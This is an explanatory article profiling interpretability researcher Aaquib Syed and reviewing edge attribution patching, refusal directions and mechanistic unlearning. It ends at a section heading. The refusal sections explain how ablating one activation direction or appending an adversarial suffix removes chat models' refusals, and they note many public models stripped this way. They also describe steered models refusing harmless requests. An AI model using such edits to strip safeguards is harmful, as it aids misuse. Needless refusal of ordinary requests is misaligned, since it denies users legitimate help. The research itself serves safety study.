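# Aaquib Syed: refusal directions, mechanistic unlearning and the link to latent adversarial training

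## Who is Aaquib Syed, and how do researchers find the parts of a model behind a behaviour?

Aaquib Syed researches mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. He studied at the University of Maryland, College Park, and was an undergraduate there in October 2024, according to the course page *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024). His papers, all co-written, mostly concern finding the parts of a language model that matter for a behaviour and changing the model by altering those parts.

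In 2023, *Prune and Tune* (Syed and Guo, 2023) showed that a little retraining during pruning (deleting a model's weights so that it needs less computation to run) improves the pruned model. In October 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) described a fast way to find the connections a model relies on for a task. Over the winter of 2023–24, Syed joined interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's stream of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. That stream produced *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a forum post that later became a conference paper, with Syed as third author. It traced chat models' refusals to a single direction in their activations. Later in 2024, Guo and Syed were equal first authors, in an order decided by coin flip, of *Mechanistic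 Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to remove it.

Syed did not write *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), though people often link him with it. He is one of fourteen people thanked in the paper for "useful conversations". Abhay Sheshadri, Phillip Guo and Aidan Ewart co-wrote both that paper and *Mechanistic Unlearning*, which Syed also co-wrote, and this probably explains the confusion.

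Syed's entry in a database of computer science authors lists nothing later than 2024. On his undated GitHub profile, he says he is interested in scalable ways to attribute and edit what language models know and do, and mentions building trading strategies for financial markets. He gives his location as College Park and names no employer. He appears to have published no essays, interviews or policy statements, so his only views on record are those he shares with co-authors.

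### What there is to find inside a model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's numbers separately. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer.

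Each layer reads from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it, so a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 directly. After the last layer, the model turns the sum at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space may stand for a concept or drive a behaviour. Researchers can look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from activations alone. Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at different layers. A sharp rise in the probes' accuracy shows where the model adds the sport to its representation of the athlete.

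A model's weights, unlike its activations, stay fixed while it runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further, usually on a small body of text chosen for some purpose. This can easily cause unintended damage to the model's other abilities, so researchers test it before and after. Syed's papers usually test with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge with four options per question, on which guessing would score 25%. Llama2-7B-chat, a small open model that Sheshadri and colleagues worked on, scored about 46% before they changed it, and a clear drop from that score would suggest such damage.

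### Activation patching

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information, but not whether the model uses that information to produce its answer. To find that out, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

Take the sentence "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". A competent model continues with "Anna". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, and have studied it heavily because even small models can do it. Activation patching on this sentence goes as follows:

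1. Run the model on the sentence, which serves as the clean prompt, and store its internal values. Record the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". Suppose the difference is 3.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt that differs in one controlled respect, here "Anna gave a book to" in the second half, so that the right answer becomes "Tom". Store those internal values too.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one internal value with its counterpart from the corrupted run. Everything downstream of that point recomputes.
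4. Measure the logit difference again. If it has dropped from 3 to 1, the value carried information about who gave the book. If it is still 3, the value made no difference by itself.

A patching result always depends on the corrupted prompt used for contrast. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that replacing a name with a random one gives the model a different problem, in which it must tell the right name from an unrelated one.

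Researchers usually use patching to find a circuit, which is the set of components and connections that carries out one task. The components (attention heads and MLPs) are the nodes of a graph, and the connections between them are its edges. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has about 32,000 edges according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Testing each edge takes a separate run of the model, and the results from one pair of prompts aren't reliable enough. Using a hundred pairs would take 3.2 million runs for a single task.

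Conmy and four colleagues had automated the search earlier in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). As Atkinson and Prakash describe it, researchers still choose the task, the test sentences, the metric and the kinds of component to consider, and ACDC automates the patching. It works backwards from the model's output, deleting each edge whose removal leaves the metric within a set tolerance, and the remaining edges form the circuit. On Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges.

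This spares the researcher's time but does little for the computer's, since ACDC still needs one run per candidate edge. (Syed and colleagues write that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. That overstates it: one run per edge means growth with roughly the square of the number of nodes, which is quite bad enough.)

### Edge attribution patching

The remedy that Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed is to estimate the effect of each patch without performing it. Nanda had already described the underlying trick, attribution patching, earlier in 2023. It relies on the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as some internal value changes. If $L$ is the metric and $e$ is the value that travels along an edge, the estimated effect of corrupting that edge is

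$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

or in words, the change in the value times the gradient of the metric at the clean value. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 0.2 on the clean prompt and 1.0 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.5. The value changes by 0.8, so the estimated effect on the metric is 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4. On a real edge the value is a long list of numbers, and the formula adds up these products across the list.

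This saves computation because three passes through the model cover all 32,000 edges for a pair of prompts. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) on the clean prompt gives every clean value, and a second on the corrupted prompt gives every corrupted value. One backward pass, the computation used in training to work out how each part of the model contributed to an error, then gives all the gradients. Standard software computes gradients for nodes and not for the edges between them, but the input to a component is the sum of the edges that enter it, so each of those edges has the same gradient as the input.

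Edge attribution patching, or EAP, averages these scores over many prompt pairs, ignores their signs, ranks the edges and keeps as many of the top ones as the researcher wants.

According to the paper, Syed and Rager had the idea of combining ACDC with attribution patching and built the first prototypes, which grew out of a hackathon project. Conmy advised them to score edges instead of nodes, and Syed was then the first to find that this beat ACDC. All three worked on the experiments.

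They tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than and, in a much smaller model, Docstring, which involves completing the documentation of a Python function. Other researchers had already worked out a circuit for each task by hand, and these circuits served as the correct answers. Each method's score was the area under a curve that compares how many true circuit edges it keeps with how many false ones it lets in at every possible cut-off (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). EAP scored highest on two tasks. ACDC scored highest on the other when it used KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole set of output probabilities has shifted.

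That supports the title, but the abstract's broader claim that EAP outperforms all existing methods is harder to defend. The paper compares EAP directly only with ACDC and, on Docstring, with exact patching. For other methods, it relies on ACDC having beaten its predecessors. But Atkinson and Prakash give ACDC an average area of 0.596, against 0.692 for subnetwork probing, an older method that learns which components to keep. Subnetwork probing also finds apparently working circuits in networks with scrambled weights, though, where there should be none.

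### Where the straight line goes wrong

EAP measures the metric's slope at the clean value and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the corrupted value, which is often false. Suppose that in the toy example the slope is −0.5 only until the value reaches 0.6 and zero after that. The real effect of the patch is then −0.2, half the estimate.

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects on Docstring, where the model was small enough to patch every edge, and found poor agreement. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and on average made an edge look about twice as important as it was. When the researchers gradually moved some badly misjudged edges from their clean to their corrupted values, the metric curved away from its initial slope. These edges all started at the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it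 first assigns to tokens, and the researchers suspect that a blend of two embeddings is unlike the inputs the model normally handles.

A flat gradient is worse, because the estimate then carries no information. KL divergence is the standard example. It compares the patched model with the original, so it is zero before any patching, and it can never be negative. The starting point is therefore a minimum, where every gradient is zero. This makes every estimated effect zero too, even for an edge whose removal would ruin the answer. EAP cannot use KL divergence for this reason, so the authors used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

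Such rough estimates can beat a method based on real patches probably because circuit finding depends on ranking the edges correctly, and the scores can be quite inaccurate without changing the ranking much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives this explanation. Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP for a first round of pruning and then running ACDC on the remaining edges. On Docstring, the only task where they tried the combination, it did better than EAP alone.

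### The method in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The 2023 test had a weakness that its authors acknowledged: circuits that people find by hand are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy measure of success. Mueller and colleagues mostly avoid hand-made answer keys. They keep a method's top-ranked edges, patch all the others with values from a different prompt, and check how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. They repeat this at sizes from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them and add up the gaps, so that 0 is a perfect score. Some of their results, with MCQA standing for simple multiple-choice questions and ARC for school science questions:

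| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, MCQA | Llama-3.1 8B, ARC (hard set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow to run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG, a 2024 refinement of EAP by Hanna and colleagues, moves the input in several small steps between the clean and corrupted prompts and averages the gradients at those steps. This removes much of the error caused by bends and flat spots. In the toy example, the average slope along the whole path is −0.25, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives the correct answer, −0.2. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG performed best on average, though plain EAP was still competitive and did better on the hard science questions.

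Surprisingly, exact patching did far worse than its own approximation on Qwen, and also on a small model that the benchmark's builders had trained to contain a known circuit. On the small model, exact patching scored 0.28 at picking out the true edges, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.73 for EAP. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did badly because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. They also note that both methods test edges one at a time, which can mislead when several edges do the same job. The results suggest that, with a fixed amount of compute, many rough measurements can be more useful than a few exact ones, but they aren't evidence that approximating is better in itself.

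Researchers now use EAP more as a component of other methods than as an alternative to them. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of three EAP variants with those of edge pruning, a slower technique that learns which edges to keep by training. This raised the average from 1.59 for EAP-IG alone to 1.83 on the benchmark measure that rewards circuits that do the task well, but brought no gain on the measure in the table above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, notes that methods that learn the circuit by optimisation usually find sparser circuits than the EAP family does. The EAP family remains the usual starting point for everyday work, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit from July, recommends EAP-IG as its default.

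The most detailed study of these errors is *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026). It compared estimated with true effects for individual components, mostly attention heads, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. The error was almost unrelated to curvature at the patched component itself, which earlier fixes had tried to correct for. Their correction adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes, and requires one more backward pass.

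For the IOI circuit in GPT-2, the uncorrected estimates identified 19 of the 20 most important heads. The head they missed ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate. The estimates were much less accurate for factual recall. For the five most important components, the typical error was 42 to 69% of the full range of true effects on factual prompts, compared with 15 to 22% on IOI.

Those figures for factual prompts matter for Syed's later work because *Mechanistic Unlearning* used attribution patching to locate facts, as a "fast and acceptably accurate" substitute for a slower method that intervenes directly. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the error on factual prompts was 61% for Gemma-2-9B, one of the three models in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Guo and colleagues found this kind of localization a poor guide for editing, but bad estimates cannot be the whole reason, because the slower method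 guided edits poorly too.

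## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

The project that Syed joined at MATS began as a search for a circuit. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads and MLPs produce the refusals. In their April 2024 forum post, they report that activation patching and attribution patching gave them the rough outlines of a circuit but little insight. They then looked for a direction in the residual stream instead. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that each of the 13 chat models they studied has one direction that controls refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

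### Removing and adding a direction

The researchers found the direction using a method called difference in means. They averaged a model's activations over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 7) and the harmless mean is (1, 3). The refusal direction is then

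$$r = (4, 7) - (1, 3) = (3, 4)$$

This vector has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which points the same way but has length 1.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation $x$ lies along that direction:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

For the harmful mean, (4, 7), the dot product $x \cdot \hat{r}$ is 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.8, 6.4), leaves (−0.8, 0.6). For the harmless mean, (1, 3), the dot product is 3, and subtracting (1.8, 2.4) also leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The two means are identical after ablation, so the model can no longer get information from the difference between them.

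Activation addition does the opposite. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless mean (1, 3) gives the harmful mean, (4, 7), so an average harmless request now has the same activation as an average harmful one.

The direction is necessary for refusal if ablating it stops refusals, and sufficient if adding it causes them. A direction that merely accompanied refusal, as a probe might find, would fail both tests.

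Zou and colleagues had already added a direction to one model in a 2023 paper, which the forum post credits, and raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. The surprising finding was that removing a single direction stopped refusals.

### What happened in 13 models

The 13 models were all open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues computed each model's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. They checked the answers to harmful requests for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate safety model to judge whether the answers were actually harmful. Both checks are necessary because an answer can contain no refusal phrase and still be harmless.

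The direction passed both tests in every model. Some of the refusals it caused were funny. When asked for five books about machine learning, Gemma 7B declined, saying this would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

Ablation would prove little if it damaged the model generally, since a broken model doesn't refuse either. For the largest model in each family, MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell slightly but consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found that part of this drop comes from the crude method used to find the direction. Directions they found by optimisation reduced the drop by 40% on average.

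Llama-2 was a partial exception. With its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), the altered model refused more often than it did without the prompt. This may be because the prompt includes instructions to behave safely, which the model can follow like any other instruction, without the refusal direction.

According to Arditi and colleagues, Syed ran early experiments on the causal effect of various directions. He also found the adversarial suffix analysed in their paper, a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The paper found that this suffix suppresses the refusal direction. This suggests that at least one prompt-based attack acts on the same internal signal as ablation, although the authors note that they studied only one suffix in one model.

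### Safety training and open weights

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" argues that current safety training is brittle, because a behaviour that developers train into a model can depend on one dimension out of thousands. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can edit them to disable refusal permanently. This matters for open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download and alter.

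In the forum post, Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing the result created no new risk. People already knew how to undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning, and versions of the same models without safety training were publicly available. They hoped their finding would inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models. In the paper, however, they accept that the method makes misuse slightly easier, but maintain that the risk of releasing weights stays much the same.

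Nanda, who supervised the project, had expected anyone who really wanted a model without refusals to fine-tune one. "I was wrong on that one", he writes in an undated review beneath the forum post, because there was real demand for something easier. By his count, about 5,000 models on a public repository carry a label derived from the technique. He still thinks that such models would have existed anyway, and that the paper mattered more for research than for misuse.

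His admission weakens the argument that a new attack is harmless if people already know of a harder one, since ease seems to have affected how many people tried. But it strengthens the paper's point that developers who release a model's weights can't rely on its refusal training to survive.

The authors warn that their claim may not hold for larger, proprietary or future models, and that better ways of finding the direction probably exist. They don't know how a model computes the direction from harmful text or turns it into a refusal. They named the "refusal direction" for what it does and make no claim about what it represents, which might be "harm", "danger" or no concept that people have a word for.

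### Eleven kinds of refusal

A difference in means is always a single vector, even if the model's representation of refusal is more complicated. All the evidence that refusal depends on one direction therefore comes from ablation and addition. Arditi and colleagues tried these only on refusals of harmful requests, but models also refuse for many other reasons.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These include refusals of requests that concern crime or hate speech, are too incomplete to answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

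They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Even so, steering along any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 200 prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, each of the 11 directions pushed both refusal rates to 92% or more. The wording of the refusals differed, however. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, while directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

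At strengths where a model refuses almost everything, differences between the directions can hardly show, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Joad and colleagues also found the same trade-off at weaker strengths, though the non-safety directions took effect a little more gradually. The one clear exception was the direction from incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which barely changed the refusal rates, leaving them at 50% and 47%.

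Removing a direction had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the non-safety requests.

The two-number example helps to explain why steering along either of two refusal directions can trigger the same refusals, while ablating one direction leaves much of the other intact. Suppose that safety refusals use the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another kind of refusal uses (1, 0), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. Pushing an activation 5 units along (1, 0) also moves it 3 units along the safety direction, so a strong enough push along either direction triggers safety refusals. But ablating the safety direction from an activation of (5, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has length 4, so four fifths of the other signal survives.

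The ablation figures need some caution because the same paper reports another result that is hard to reconcile with a collapse of safety refusals. On a pooled set of prompts, removing the core safety direction reversed only 2 to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal together reversed 70 to 87%. Both results fit the paper's conclusion that the kinds of refusal overlap heavily but are not identical, though the exact size of the overlap is uncertain.

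They looked for the common part with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation down into a few active features from a very large set. They found a small core of features shared across the 11 kinds, and many others specific to a single style or subject.

Some of the spread between directions may come from the subject matter of the prompts, since requests about crime and incomplete requests differ in much more than the reason for refusing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. One prompt might ask for an invented person's phone number, which the model cannot know, and another might ask for a real person's number, which it should not give out. Each of these two prompts had a near-identical control that the model should answer.

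With prompts matched in this way, the directions for "I don't know" and "I won't" had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. This is higher than the typical figure from Joad and colleagues, although Son and colleagues took it from the layer where agreement was greatest. (They also report that the shared part of each direction has a length of 0.92 to 0.95. That follows from the cosines by Pythagoras, so it isn't separate evidence.)

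A probe trained to recognise safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Cones of refusal directions

Even for harmful requests alone, the mean difference isn't the only direction that works. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others by optimisation and found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. Given several directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, a cone contains every mixture

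$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

apart from zero. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Ablating a direction from inside the cone reduces refusal of harmful requests, and adding it causes refusal of harmless ones.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that those in the interior also worked. Performance fell as they added dimensions, and the weakest directions in the larger cones did much worse than the best. Bigger models supported cones of more dimensions, perhaps because their activations also have more dimensions.

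Removing one refusal direction has a large effect even though many directions carry refusal, partly because directions at right angles can still affect each other. Ablating one leaves the other unchanged at that point, but later layers combine the activations non-linearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction at right angles to the mean difference, the mean difference also became weaker in later layers. Ablating the mean difference likewise weakened the other direction.

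They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed, and each had a much larger effect than a random direction, though those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had more effect than removing one, which suggests they belong to partly separate mechanisms.

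This is good evidence against the idea that each model has exactly one refusal direction. It is weaker evidence about how models normally refuse, because optimisation can find a direction that changes refusal when researchers intervene on it but that ordinary requests hardly affect. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised text can suppress one of the independent directions, but everyday prompts may not. They note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

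### Is it a direction for harm?

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests, which models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which models usually answer. This comparison can't separate the harmfulness of a request from the decision to refuse it. In the case of Gemma's reply about machine learning books, for example, the added direction could have made the request look harmful, or it could simply have triggered a refusal with a stock excuse.

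Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model would go on to answer were close to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were close to those for harmless requests that it answered.

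The first position therefore gives a harmfulness direction, and the last gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. Adding either direction to a harmless request causes a refusal, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ.

To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request about baking a cake, the answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The slides also give the example of a request about making a bomb, which normally gets "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No".

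That answer makes sense if the direction pushes the model towards refusal words such as "No", but makes little sense if the direction represents danger. A reader of the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, and that the result might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. The authors replied that "refusal" describes the direction's function, and that the refusal it produces may be shallow, more a matter of producing refusal tokens than of declining to answer. This seems right, and it narrows the original claim considerably.

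The separation may have a practical use. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal, so Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses this signal. In persuasion attacks on Qwen2, it identified 75% of the harmful prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Persuasion was a particularly favourable case, but across the full range of attacks they still describe Latent Guard as comparable or better. A detector like this can help a company that runs the model on its own computers, but it can't protect published weights, because users can run the model without it. *HARC* (2026), a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, has a similar limit, because it aims to resist attacks through prompts, not edits to the weights.

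The gap between recognising a problem and refusing also appears outside safety. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics and coding questions that have no valid answer. The models' activations contained a usable signal that no answer existed, but the models often answered anyway because the refusal mechanism didn't respond to that signal. Son and colleagues found a large overlap between kinds of refusal, but they kept only questions that all six of their models refused. The two findings are compatible if models detect different problems in different ways but share more of the machinery that produces the refusal.

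### The claim that survives

The single-direction claim is best supported as a claim about control. In many chat models, researchers can find one direction that stops most refusals of harmful requests when removed and causes refusals of harmless ones when added. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a clear direction of this kind in three small models, and in two of them, intervening along it made every reply begin with refusal wording. This is consistent with the shallow reading, in which the direction mainly affects how an answer begins.

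A single direction can control refusal, but it doesn't account for every kind of refusal and probably doesn't represent harm. Other directions can also control refusal.

The refusal direction is clearer in some models than in others. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that it gave a strong signal in Llama-3.1-8B but a weak and noisy one in Qwen3-8B. Models that reason in writing before they answer may depend on it less. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that one such model's written reasoning carried part of the refusal.

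## Does knowing where a fact is stored help to remove it?

A chat model that refuses to explain something dangerous still holds the knowledge, and anyone who disables the refusal can get at it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, for example by finding the weights that store it and changing them. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that knowing where a model stores a fact gave almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

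### Causal tracing

They located facts with causal tracing, a method related to activation patching that repairs a damaged run of the model instead of damaging a clean one. In one example, a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle", giving that word a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens of the name cuts the probability to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability is restored. If the probability rises to 0.5, those layers have restored about 54% of the loss, so they presumably carry much of the information.

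Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and tried to overwrite each fact at nine different layers. Their main editing method was ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to one MLP's weights. Edits were not generally more successful where tracing effects were larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

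Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In those tests, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all layers add to the same residual stream. Causal tracing shows where a fact passes through the model, which may not be the best place to change it.

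### Lookup and extraction

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues, who thank Hase for advice, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. But they argue that localization can still help, depending on what researchers try to locate.

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model's first layers combine the tokens of the name so that the activation at "Jordan" represents the player and not the country. Over the next few layers, in a stage called fact lookup, MLPs add stored facts about him, including his sport. Later, in attribute extraction, attention heads move the sport to the last token, where the heads and some late MLPs turn it into a high logit for "basketball".

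If someone trains the model to answer "golf" by changing only the extraction stage, the model gives the new answer to this prompt, but the early MLPs still add basketball to Jordan's representation. A multiple-choice question requires a different form of answer, so the model may retrieve basketball by another route. If the training changes the lookup stage instead, the early MLPs no longer add basketball, so the model can't retrieve it by any route.

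Guo and colleagues coined the term "output tracing" for methods that judge a component by its effect on the final answer. They expected such methods to favour extraction components, which affect the answer directly. They count causal tracing, attribution patching, ACDC and Syed's edge attribution patching as output tracing. They tested only the first two, so the paper doesn't show how edge attribution patching would have done.

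Their explanation fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. When they edited 16 general facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues used training to choose about 6 million weights to switch off within each selection. For causal tracing, these made up similar shares of the extraction MLPs (0.15%) and the lookup MLPs (0.13%).

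Other work also suggests that unlearning often leaves stored knowledge in place. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found that existing methods barely change the weights that encode a concept and mostly suppress their effect while the model runs. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning left activations nearly unchanged through the first two thirds of the layers and altered them sharply only in the later ones.

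### Finding the lookup layers and training them

For athletes, the probes' accuracy at predicting the sport rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so the researchers treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage. Some attention heads in those layers also affected the sport signal, but the researchers excluded them because they might have other functions.

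Probes need a small set of possible answers, which general facts don't have, so the researchers used path patching for those facts. This method corrupts the signal along one route between two components and leaves the other routes unchanged. They first patched the direct routes from each component to the output, and classed the components with large effects as the extraction stage. They then patched the routes from each MLP to those components, and classed the MLPs that changed the answer most as the lookup stage.

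After choosing the components, they froze all the other weights and trained the chosen ones to minimise

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Each term is a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the desired token a low probability. If the model gives "golf" a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and at 90% it is 0.1. The injection term rewards the new answer, and the retain term rewards correct answers about everyone else. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) term rewards good predictions on the Pile, a large collection of general text, to protect the model's other abilities. The λs set how much each term counts. To erase a fact without replacing it, the researchers swapped the injection term for one that penalises the old answer.

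### What the edits achieved

The sports data covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. The general facts came from CounterFact, a standard dataset for model editing, and the researchers kept only those the model already knew well. They changed 16 or 64 facts at a time in each of the three models. In other tests, they reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, or tried to erase one sport's athletes.

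The lookup, output-tracing and random selections had the same number of trainable weights. Two other baselines, which trained all the MLPs or the whole model, had more.

Nearly every edit worked on the prompt used in training, so harder tests are more useful for comparing them. When the researchers edited the model to link selected athletes to new sports and then tested it with multiple-choice questions, lookup edits produced the new answer more often than any other kind, by a margin of over 40%. Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about facts from CounterFact.

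The results for erasing basketball show how misleading the original prompt can be:

| Weights trained | Old answer, original prompt | Old answer, multiple choice | Other facts correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0% | 77% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20% | 85% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
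| All MLPs | 0% | 28% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The edit based on attribution patching, an output-tracing method, looks perfect on the original prompt, but the model still picks basketball in 77% of the multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model, with no localization, lowers this to 20%, so most of fact lookup's advantage over output tracing can be achieved without localization. Fact lookup lowers the rate further by a smaller amount and does slightly less damage elsewhere.

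An earlier workshop version, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), reported that edits guided by automated localization could be smaller but were much less robust.

### The relearning test

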